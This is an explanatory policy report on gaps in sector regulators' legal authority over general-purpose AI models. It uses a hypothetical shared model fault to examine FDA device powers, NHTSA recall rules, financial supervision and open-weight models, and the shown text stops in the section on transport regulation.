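# Gaps in sector regulators' authority over general-purpose AI models

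## One AI model under many regulated industries

Sector regulators, such as medical agencies, vehicle-safety authorities, bank supervisors and telephone regulators, are public bodies whose powers cover one industry or one class of products. Each oversees the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in its own industry. Until a few years ago, most of that AI was built for one task, such as scoring loan applications or reading X-rays, and was used only in the industry it was made for. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained for no single task and adapted to many. The same model can draft discharge letters in a hospital and answer billing queries for a telephone company. Each regulator can act on what happens in its own industry, but it may have no power over the shared model.

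*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between narrow and general-purpose systems to how they are trained. The builder of a narrow system starts with a task and a set of examples with correct answers. The builder of a general-purpose language model trains it to fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, and what the model learns is useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. Another company can then adapt the finished model without knowing how the builder made it, and the builder need not know what that company wants it for.

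### From the developer to the hospital

Alder is a hypothetical general-purpose model. Its developer, the company that trained it, keeps its parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) on the servers of a cloud host, which rents out computing power and also sells access to Alder. A customer's software sends text to those servers over the internet and gets a reply. The customer never holds a copy of the model.

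A medical software company writes instructions that turn Alder into a triage tool, which reads an emergency department's front-desk notes and ranks patients by urgency. It sells the tool to a hospital. A bank fine-tunes Alder, training it further on the bank's own examples, to summarise loan applications and recommend a decision to the loan officer. A carmaker uses Alder to interpret drivers' spoken requests and pass them to the vehicle's other software. A telephone company uses it for customer service, including cancellations. All these organisations are deployers, meaning that they use the model or build it into a product.

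Suppose that Alder sometimes drops a "not" from a long passage. A patient who is not responding to medication moves down the queue, and an applicant who has not missed a payment is refused. A driver who asked not to take the motorway is sent onto it, and a telephone customer who wrote that she did not want to close her account loses her line. This is a shared fault, a defect in a general-purpose model that appears in every product built on it. Each complaint would go to a different regulator, with no visible connection to the others.

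Tracing any of the complaints back to Alder would be hard. Wang and colleagues argue that once somebody has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, nobody can clearly tell which company is responsible for which behaviour. The bank's own training examples might have caused the error in the loan assistant, or hidden it for a while.

Real supply chains look much like this one. Microsoft says it built its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models, into the patient-records software that Epic supplies to American hospitals. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, Epic names OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the outside models its software uses. Anthropic, a rival developer, also presents Epic as a customer in *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*. A hospital that buys from one software company may therefore depend on two AI developers with which it has no contract.

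### How many regulated firms share a developer

The best figures come from finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and 130 regulatory authorities around the world. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms use models from several developers, so fewer firms would be unable to work without OpenAI's models than the 76% that would notice losing them. Most of the common uses were internal, such as process automation. Of the regulators, 48% used OpenAI's models themselves.

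In a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises firms' conduct, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, against 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The sample was small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). "Outside suppliers" also includes sellers of ordinary software as well as developers of general-purpose models. In an earlier round of the survey, which dealt more directly with models, the three largest suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that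 firms named (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024).

The evidence for hospitals is less direct. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 American hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI in 2025. Of those hospitals, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the supplier of their patient records system; 53% of all the hospitals used Epic's records system. The survey covered who supplied the tools but not whose models they used. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* lists HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the early adopters of a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to health organisations. OpenAI therefore supplies both large hospital groups and most of the surveyed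 financial firms, but these sources do not show how many hospitals a fault in its models would affect.

Using different models for different jobs, or buying from several developers, gives only partial protection. European Central Bank research found that firms could share risks through the same AI technology even when they used it for different tasks, EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Apparently independent systems can also fail together because they share infrastructure and data, according to research described in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

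### Product, activity and firm

A regulator has only the powers that legislation gives it. In the United States, Congress defines each agency's field in an organic statute. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance. An agency that tries to extend its field takes a legal risk, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers and, according to Sharma and Rozenshtein, increasingly read organic statutes narrowly. British and European regulators also depend on powers conferred by legislation. A regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the products, activities and firms a regulator may control and those it may not.

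A sector regulator can have legal authority over a person or company because of the product they make, the activity they carry out, or the kind of firm they are. A medical regulator controls devices and can act against whoever makes them. Rules on activities such as consumer lending or carrying telephone calls bind anyone who does those things. A company with a banking licence answers to its supervisor for most of how it runs its business, including the software it buys.

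Alder's developer may fall under none of these. The triage tool is a medical product because the software company sells it for ranking patients, whereas the developer offers a model for general use and may never have heard of the hospital. The developer doesn't lend money, carry calls or hold a banking licence. The car is perhaps the closest case, since a vehicle regulator with powers over parts suppliers could argue that Alder is a part, but Alder runs on a host's servers and the carmaker chose what to connect it to.

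The position changes if the developer starts to sell its own triage tool. It also changes where legislators have extended a regulator's powers from firms to their suppliers. The UK has done this with critical third parties, which are suppliers so important to financial firms that financial regulators may oversee them directly. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated four, all of them companies that sell cloud services. On those facts, financial regulators might be able to oversee Alder's host but not Alder's developer.

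*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts AI rules by whether they are triggered by a property of the model, how someone uses it, or the character of the company that develops it. Product and activity hooks depend on use, while firm hooks depend on the character of the bank, not the developer. No sector statute of the kinds described so far is triggered by Alder's own properties or by the company that trained it.

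There is a respectable case for leaving things that way. Wang and colleagues call general-purpose models a poor target for regulation, because a model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and screens tenants has no single purpose against which to judge it. A rule for the model itself must then rest on technical features, like its size or the computing power used to train it, which correspond poorly to the harm done in any one use. Nobody can say what a safe Alder looks like in general, the way a medical regulator can for a triage tool. This is a good argument about where to set standards, but it is weaker on emergencies, when the fault is already known and someone has to remove it from every product at once. Wang and colleagues also reject the idea that developers should escape responsibility, partly because developers keep control over the systems they release.

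For now, responsibility for AI tends to fall on the deployer. In Garvey and colleagues' survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, their most common answer. Only 18% of the firms and 16% of the vendors agreed.

### Four ways of "stopping the AI"

After a serious failure of the triage tool, a minister or a newspaper might demand that somebody "stop the AI", which could mean any of four different orders.

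| Order | Who must obey | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a product | The company that makes the product | Alder, and every other product built on it |
| Forbid a firm to use a supplier | The firm, such as the bank | Alder for all other customers, including other banks |
| Cut off one industry | The developer, and the host if it sells access | Alder in every other industry |
| Halt the model for all users | The developer and every host | Only copies that neither the developer nor a host controls |

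An order to withdraw the triage tool binds the medical software company. Hospitals lose the tool, but the company may be free to rebuild it on another model and apply to sell it again. Alder's developer loses some business but has no duty to repair the model.

A ban on using a supplier applies to the customer. The bank must disconnect its loan assistant, but the developer is not a party to the order. If the regulator issues the same ban to every bank it supervises, the result is a sector suspension, which stops a model's use in one industry and leaves it running in others.

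A regulator with power over the developer could instead order it to cut off an industry, which would achieve the same result, but the developer may be unable to identify that industry's use well. Requests from the emergency department arrive under the software company's account. Hospital staff who use a general office assistant built on Alder look like any other office workers, and customers who came through the cloud host may be known only to the host. The developer could cancel the accounts it recognises as medical and still miss much of the medical use.

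A model-wide halt withdraws a model from all its users, whatever they use it for. This avoids the sorting problem, but the bank, the carmaker and the telephone company lose Alder along with the hospital, and so do students and shopkeepers whom no sector regulator was trying to protect. In one such halt, a US order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and an executive of the rival developer Cohere has since cited the suspension as a warning to companies that rely on one provider, as Dunham (2026) reports in *The case for keeping your AI options open*.

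A regulator without the power to give any of these orders can still ask developers to take the same steps. Developers have reasons to cooperate, including their reputation, but they don't have to.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An order to a developer is useful only if the developer can carry it out, and with a hosted model it usually can. Alder's parameters stay on servers that the developer or its host controls. Every product must query those servers for each patient or caller, and each customer's software identifies itself with an account key. The developer can cancel the triage tool's key, so that the tool fails at its next request, or shut Alder down for everybody. Sometimes others must act too. A host that runs Alder on its own account would have to act as well, and a carmaker that had stored a compact copy inside the vehicle would have to send a software update to disable it.

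An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run. If the developer had published Alder this way, the bank could have run it on its own machines, and the developer could not have seen or refused the bank's requests. The developer could take down the download page and stop issuing corrections, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some 30 countries, also says that released models cannot be recalled and that anyone with technical access can remove their safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds that misuse of such models is harder to trace.

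Many deployers use open-weight models through a host because they lack the computers to run the models themselves. The host can switch off its own copy, but the deployer can then move to another host, perhaps in another country, without asking the developer.

For open-weight models, then, orders to the developer lose most of their effect, but a sector regulator's ordinary powers are weakened less. If their regulators order it, the medical software company must still withdraw the triage tool and the bank must still disconnect its loan assistant, wherever the parameters are stored. This already matters in finance, where 15% of the firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its parameters, though some of those firms may well access the models through a host.

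## Medical regulators: power over the device and its maker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can force a dangerous medical device off the market, whatever technology it contains, but it has no such power over software in general. The FDA must find a medical device built on Alder before it can act on a fault in Alder, and the seller may well dispute that its product is a device.

### How software becomes a medical device

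Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component, part or accessory, intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. Because the definition depends on intent, the same program can be a device when one company sells it and ordinary software when another does. Under FDA regulations, the relevant intent is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, usually the seller. The agency can infer that intent from advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

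By that measure, the triage tool has a medical purpose and Alder, which its developer sells for general use, does not. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review.

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The exclusion that matters most here, in section 520(o)(1)(E), covers some clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. According to the American Hospital Association, Congress wanted to exempt low-risk tools while letting the FDA continue to regulate software that replaces a clinician's judgement.

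A product must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

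The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation rather than several options. The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without going back to Congress.

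Even so, the triage tool would probably remain a device. A language model cannot reliably show how it arrived at a ranking, and a nurse in a crowded emergency department has little time to check the ranking. If receptionists use the tool, it also fails the requirement that recommendations go to a health professional.

The FDA can also bring excluded decision support software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment, so this route is poorly suited to an emergency.

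### Chatbots that answer medical questions

A general chatbot usually falls outside device law because its developer does not intend it for medical use. The developer offers it for writing letters, fixing code and answering questions on any subject, though some users ask about chest pain. A chatbot that is not a device does not need the exclusion for decision support, which covers only recommendations to health professionals and so would not apply to advice for patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot that users can connect to their medical records, and said it did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment.

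A statement like that helps the company but does not settle the matter. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs and how people use it, as well as the claims made for it. FDA officials take a similar view of risk. They think adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive if the rest of it steers the patient towards some action. According to Innolitics, they would also judge a long conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions.

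Those remarks concern products that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) complains that the FDA has not said which generative functions count as devices.

As a result, a start-up that sells patients a symptom checker may need FDA authorisation, while a general chatbot that gives the same answer to the same question needs none. A company reduces its legal risk with every medical claim it drops from its advertising. The FDA does have reason for restraint, because search engines and medical encyclopaedias also answer questions about chest pain, and the agency could hardly review them all.

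Some products built on language models go through review. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc through its 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics describes the device as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. That design limits what a faulty model can do, because the protocol chooses the action, but an error in the conversation could still give the protocol wrong information about the patient.

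### What the FDA can order

The FDA has strong powers over any product that counts as a medical device. The main powers differ in what the agency must find before using them and in who must obey.

| Order | What the FDA must find | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Stop distribution, then recall (section 518(e)) | A reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death | The "appropriate person", including manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers |
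| Repair, replace or refund (section 518(b)) | An unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, from a badly designed or badly made device | Manufacturers, importers and distributors |
| Suspend or withdraw approval (section 515(e)) | For suspension, the same probability of serious harm as for a recall; for withdrawal, usually that the device is unsafe or ineffective | The company that holds the approval |
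| Ban (section 516) | Substantial deception, or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, that labelling has not corrected | Everyone who makes or sells that kind of device |

The recall power is the quickest. The FDA first orders the company to stop distributing the device at once and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within ten days, and the agency can widen the order into a recall only afterwards. It cannot recall a device from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use, which could matter for a triage tool that staff depend on. Most companies recall faulty devices voluntarily, so the FDA seldom has to issue an order.

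Withdrawing approval is of limited use for AI devices, because only the highest-risk devices receive approval. Most AI devices enter the market through the 510(k) process, and the FDA's power to take back a 510(k) clearance is less secure. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not simply reconsider an old clearance when Congress had provided a separate procedure for reclassifying a device.

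A ban can cover products from many makers at once. In principle, the FDA might be able to ban triage devices built on Alder as a category. It would have to do so by regulation, and it has rarely used this power. A ban would still leave Alder available to anyone not making a banned device.

### Is the model a component?

A developer whose model runs inside a device seems to count as a component supplier, and the FDA places few requirements on component suppliers. They generally do not have to register with the agency. Its quality-system rules, which govern how companies design, test and document their devices, do not bind them either, although the FDA encourages them to follow the relevant parts.

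The FDA's rules place the duties on the maker of the finished device, which must evaluate its suppliers. Since February 2026 those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard. It requires a device maker to have, where applicable, a written agreement that its supplier will announce changes in advance. The supplier's duty to announce changes comes from that contract, so the FDA has to work through the device maker.

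Alder may not even be a component. The regulation says components can include software, but only software intended to be part of a finished device. The triage company certainly intends this, but the developer may not, and the hospital receives no copy of Alder. The nearest precedent is the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, such as an operating system inside a patient monitor. The device maker cannot control how its supplier develops such software but remains responsible for the safety of the device.

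The statute gives the FDA more room to act than the agency's own regulations do. The statutory definition of a device includes components, and the "appropriate person" in the recall section need not be the company that made the finished product. FDA lawyers could argue that a developer which knowingly serves a medical customer is supplying part of a device and must stop. Their case would be stronger if the developer marketed a medical version of the model or helped the customer adapt it for triage.

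Even if the FDA won that argument, its order would cover only the device. The developer might have to close the triage company's account, and perhaps those of other device makers, but it could keep selling the same faulty model to the bank.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is the agency's most detailed treatment so far of devices that depend on another developer's model. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether its existing legal powers cover the ideas in it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, judges that the suggestions for design and testing fit existing processes, while those for monitoring devices after sale may need new authority. The agency's leaders presented the paper as supporting both innovation and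 safety, and the FDA press release linked it to the Trump administration's aim of bringing medical products to market faster with AI.

The agency would evaluate the final device as people use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". It would rate each device on two scales. The first measures how independently the device acts, ranging from giving general information to directing someone's action to acting without supervision. The second measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause if someone relied on it. The triage tool would score high on the second scale, because a patient it wrongly places near the back of the queue could die.

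Testing would be modelled on how medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors, who cannot practise on every possible case before they qualify. The device would first be tested on benchmarks covering up to ten elements, including recognising emergencies, asking the right follow-up questions and staying within its assigned task. Its maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, using one of five methods. The least demanding is to run the device on past patients' records. Another is shadow deployment, in which the device produces answers that the treating clinicians do not see. The most demanding is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

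One benchmark element, robustness, involves repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations. Such a test might well expose Alder's tendency to drop a "not". But it would test the triage tool, with its own instructions and safeguards, so the FDA would learn little from the result about the bank's loan assistant.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper and argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. The firm is paid to get devices cleared, so it has an interest in looser requirements before sale. Its point about detection is still sound, particularly for a model that changes after the study ends. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar bargain before and, in her experience, has been reluctant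 to follow through. If the FDA did follow through this time, it would depend more heavily on its power to stop a device quickly.

### When the developer changes the model

Unlike a conventional device, the triage tool can change even if the medical software company that makes it does nothing. Alder's developer can release a new version, adjust which requests the model refuses or alter the format of its replies. Hospitals would then be using a tool that behaves differently from the one the FDA reviewed.

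Under existing rules, the maker of a cleared device must seek a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To comply, the triage company has to know that Alder has changed and work out how the change affects its product. Hall Render notes that device makers may lack information about the underlying model's training, limitations and updates.

The FDA's options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The predetermined change control plan is a middle option, in which a maker describes planned modifications in advance to avoid a new submission for each one. This suits changes that the maker controls, but the triage company would struggle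 to describe next spring's version of Alder, which Alder's developer may not have designed yet.

In the paper, the agency asks how device makers should detect and respond to changes made by an outside developer, and suggests contracts and technical controls as possible tools. As a technical control, the triage company could run the same test cases every night and compare the results. Innolitics says it proposed this method to the FDA in 2024 for catching unannounced changes by a cloud supplier. The triage company could also ask the developer to keep it on a fixed version of the model.

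Both approaches have limits. Nightly tests detect a change only after it has reached hospitals, and only if the test cases expose it. A fixed version keeps its old faults, including the dropped "not", and is available only as long as the developer is willing to run it. If the developer retired it on short notice, the triage company would have to choose between an untested model and no product.

### A voluntary file on the model

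The FDA's idea for getting information directly from developers is a "Foundation Model Device Master File". It builds on the agency's old system of master files, created so that the FDA could confidentially examine trade secrets that suppliers to the device industry will not share with the companies they supply. One file can serve several products, for instance when different makers use the same sterilisation method.

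A file on Alder could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, the triage company would refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read it without showing it to the company. The agency could use the same file for other devices built on Alder.

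Filing a master file would be voluntary. Hall Render notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its product was safe and effective. The FDA would therefore have no approval to withdraw from the model's developer.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer might cooperate to win business from device makers, since a good file would help them get through review. But medical devices may bring in only a small part of the developer's revenue, and a file that lists the model's failures could cause it trouble if it came out in a lawsuit.

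The FDA could put pressure on model developers by refusing to authorise high-risk devices whose makers cannot supply enough information about the underlying model. Developers that wanted medical customers would then have to disclose more. This pressure works best before a device reaches patients. Once hospitals rely on Alder, the FDA cannot use the missing information to make the developer repair anything.

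### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. The "developers" in the title are the device makers, which may not be the companies that trained the models. The FDA could grant the request by placing more duties on the triage company and none on Alder's developer.

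In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk. The Chamber says that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should be enough to make software a device.

The Chamber supports the two scales as a guide to how much evidence a maker should provide, but warns that they could become an unofficial classification system. It argues that sharp boundaries between risk levels would tempt companies to design around them and pay less attention to the danger. It also objects to talk of a device's "competency" and would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device performs. These positions are a reasonable reading of the statute, which gives the FDA no authority over software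 that is not a device. But the Chamber's changes would make little difference to a fault shared by several products, because the FDA would still deal with one product at a time.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Their doubt is understandable because state boards license doctors and Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with the practice of medicine.

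No binding rule is close. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA meant the paper to inform future guidance. On 3 November, two weeks after the deadline, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described policy as something the agency planned to develop. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years, and points out that key guidance came only years after the FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI devices, issued in 2019. Meanwhile, the agency can make policy case by case, as it did when it accepted its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them.

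### A shared fault in the triage tool

Suppose a patient dies after the triage tool misreads a note saying he was not responding to medication. The hospital must report the death to the FDA and to the device's maker, which has reporting duties of its own. These reports identify the triage tool but might not mention Alder. The medical software company would have to reproduce the error, rule out its own instructions as the cause, and tell the FDA that the fault was in the model.

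If the FDA had evidence of serious danger, it could order the company to stop distributing the tool and to tell hospitals to stop using it. Because the tool runs through the company's account with the developer, the company could switch it off everywhere within minutes. If other medical devices built on Alder showed the same fault, the FDA could act against their makers too.

The FDA would first have to find the products that depend on Alder. In 2025 the agency said it would explore ways to mark devices that contain general-purpose models on its public list of AI devices. A master file would also help, because each application that referred to it would identify another such product.

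The FDA could ask the developer to repair the model, preserve the faulty version for investigation and warn its other customers. These requests would not be binding unless the agency persuaded a court that the developer was supplying part of a device. The agency could also issue a public warning, but it would have more difficulty publishing technical details from a confidential master file or passing them to the bank's supervisor.

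The loan assistant, the car's voice system and the telephone company's customer service would keep running, and so would many of the hospital's other Alder tools. Scheduling software falls outside the definition of a device, and Hall Render says some AI tools for clinical documentation and patient outreach may too. The hospital could therefore lose its triage tool and still use Alder to draft discharge letters, where a missing "not" could lead a patient to take the wrong drug. The FDA also could not stop a nurse from pasting the front-desk notes into a general chatbot.

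If the developer did repair Alder, the triage company would need to test its tool again before turning it back on, because the underlying model would have changed. It might also need a new FDA review.

### Where European and British law differ

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls at least into class IIa, which requires an assessment by an outside body. A tool that the FDA doesn't regulate because clinicians can check its reasoning may therefore be a regulated device in France or Germany. A general chatbot still tends to fall outside the regulation, because the EU definition of a device also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. When a device presents an unacceptable risk, national authorities can require its manufacturer, importers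 and distributors to correct, withdraw or recall it, but a company that only supplies the model has none of these roles.

In the UK, the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 is worded more broadly. Ministers, acting through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), can serve a safety notice to restrict the availability of a dangerous device and an information notice to demand answers. Neither notice appears to be limited to manufacturers, so the MHRA might be able to question Alder's developer about a fault in the triage tool, though still only in connection with a device. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from both agencies spoke at a conference in Boston in October 2026 about developing rules better suited to generative AI.

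## Transport regulators: power over vehicles, aircraft and operators

Transport regulators have a stronger claim over AI suppliers than medical-device regulators do. Whether software is a medical device depends on what its seller intends it for, while road-vehicle and aviation law depends more on whether a product is part of the vehicle or aircraft. A language model inside a car might therefore count as a component even if its developer never thought about cars. However, the heaviest duties fall on the carmaker or aircraft manufacturer, and a model used only to talk to passengers may never concern a safety regulator.

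In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the design of road vehicles under the Safety Act, first passed in 1966. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and do not need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA deals with dangerous faults afterwards, through recalls.

### What counts as a defect

The U.S. Code's definition of a defect is close to circular, since it "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Courts developed a fuller test, mostly in cases against General Motors in the 1970s, and NHTSA (2016) summarised it in an enforcement bulletin on automated driving. A vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, including failures from owner neglect that the manufacturer should expect. "Significant" means little more than "not trivial". NHTSA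 does not have to find the cause of the failures. If engineers do know the cause of a software fault, the agency treats the fault as a defect even if no car has failed yet.

This test suits language models because NHTSA could rely on how often Alder drops a "not" from long passages, even if nobody ever works out why it happens.

The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death to justify a recall. NHTSA can act on a prediction of harm before anyone is hurt. In a case about carburettors that could start engine fires, a court found even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable.

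Alder's fault in the car might not meet that standard. It may annoy a driver by putting her on a motorway she asked to avoid, but motorways are among the safest roads per mile. It would be different if the carmaker let Alder pass on requests about the headlights or lane-keeping, because a dropped "not" could then cause a crash. Under the bulletin, software can be defective whether or not it has a safety purpose. A design that fails to guard against foreseeable driver distraction may also be defective, so NHTSA could object to an assistant that kept drivers looking at a screen.

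### Who has to recall the car

To order a recall, NHTSA must first make an initial decision that a defect exists, publish it and give the manufacturer the evidence. The manufacturer and other interested people can then dispute it. If the agency confirms the defect in its final decision, section 30118 of the U.S. Code requires it to order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. This procedure does not let NHTSA stop distribution before a hearing, as the FDA can for medical devices.

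Manufacturers usually act before NHTSA does. A company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell NHTSA and the owners. It then cannot sell the affected vehicles or equipment until it has fixed them. NHTSA reminded the robotaxi company Waymo of this rule in a letter about a 2025 recall. Owners can generally keep driving their cars.

The law treats a defect in original equipment, meaning anything installed in the car when its first buyer receives it, as a defect in the vehicle, and treats the carmaker as the part's manufacturer. A carmaker that buys faulty brakes must therefore recall the cars itself. NHTSA's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, gives the maker of replacement equipment the same responsibility for its product.

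Suppliers of original equipment must report defects. If a supplier sold the part to only one carmaker, either company can file the report. If several carmakers used it, the supplier must report the part and each carmaker must report its own vehicles, according to the regulation on FindLaw. The recall form, which Waymo used for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), has a space for naming the manufacturers that bought the defective equipment.

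This procedure works for a shared fault, but only within one industry. If it applied to Alder, NHTSA could use a single report about one carmaker to find all the others, but the report would not lead anyone to the hospital or the bank.

Congress also allowed the Secretary of Transportation to use regulations to change the rules that make the carmaker responsible for original equipment. The department might therefore be able to shift some recall duties to software suppliers without new legislation.

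### Would Alder's developer be an equipment supplier?

NHTSA's bulletin classes software and updates installed after sale as motor vehicle equipment. It says software that connects outside devices to a vehicle could also qualify "in some circumstances". It also says that equipment suppliers, as well as carmakers, must report safety defects. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, and some commenters on the draft, including companies, disputed that software was equipment.

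Waymo has accepted the classification for its own driving software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company reported a defect in that software as an equipment manufacturer, with 1,212 units potentially affected. The report is a useful precedent for software, but Waymo built its software to drive cars, while Alder's developer built a general-purpose model.

If the carmaker installed a copy of Alder in each car at the factory, the developer would probably count as an equipment supplier. The statute covers "any system, part, or component" of a vehicle as originally manufactured. Unlike the FDA's rule on components, that wording does not depend on what the supplier intended. The developer would have to report a safety defect in Alder, and the carmaker would have to recall the cars.

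Because Alder runs on a cloud host's servers and is not installed in or on the car, it does not fit the definition of original equipment. NHTSA would have to argue instead that it is an accessory or addition, and the developer would reply that it sells a general service which the carmaker chose to connect.

If NHTSA won, then on a literal reading of the statute it could order the developer itself to remedy the fault. For recalls, the statute classes all motor vehicle equipment that is not original as replacement equipment, and the maker of replacement equipment must carry out the recall. The same might be true of a new version of Alder sent to cars after sale. The literal reading is untested against a general-purpose developer, and a court might well think it stretches a law written for tyres and brake parts.

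Often another company sits between the developer and the carmaker, such as a firm that builds Alder into a voice assistant. In a similar case for NHTSA, Berndt (1983), in *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*, told the engine maker Cummins that it was not responsible for another company's fan that never came under its control. If Cummins had fitted the fan before selling the engine, it might have had to report a defect in the fan. By that reasoning, the voice-assistant company might have to report a fault in Alder. The developer would be in the position of the fan's maker, which Berndt considered responsible for the fan.

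The remedy would apply to cars, whichever company had to act. The carmaker could disconnect Alder, switch to another model or limit the requests it passes on.

### Models that drive and models that talk

Waymo, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, provides the clearest public example of a general-purpose model contributing to driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The company trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. The model handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn round. A separate component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and both feed into the part of the system that generates the car's path.

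In August, Waymo (2026) described the model's contributions as "hints" and gave the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand. A wrong hint could still change where the car goes, so the defect law covers this use.

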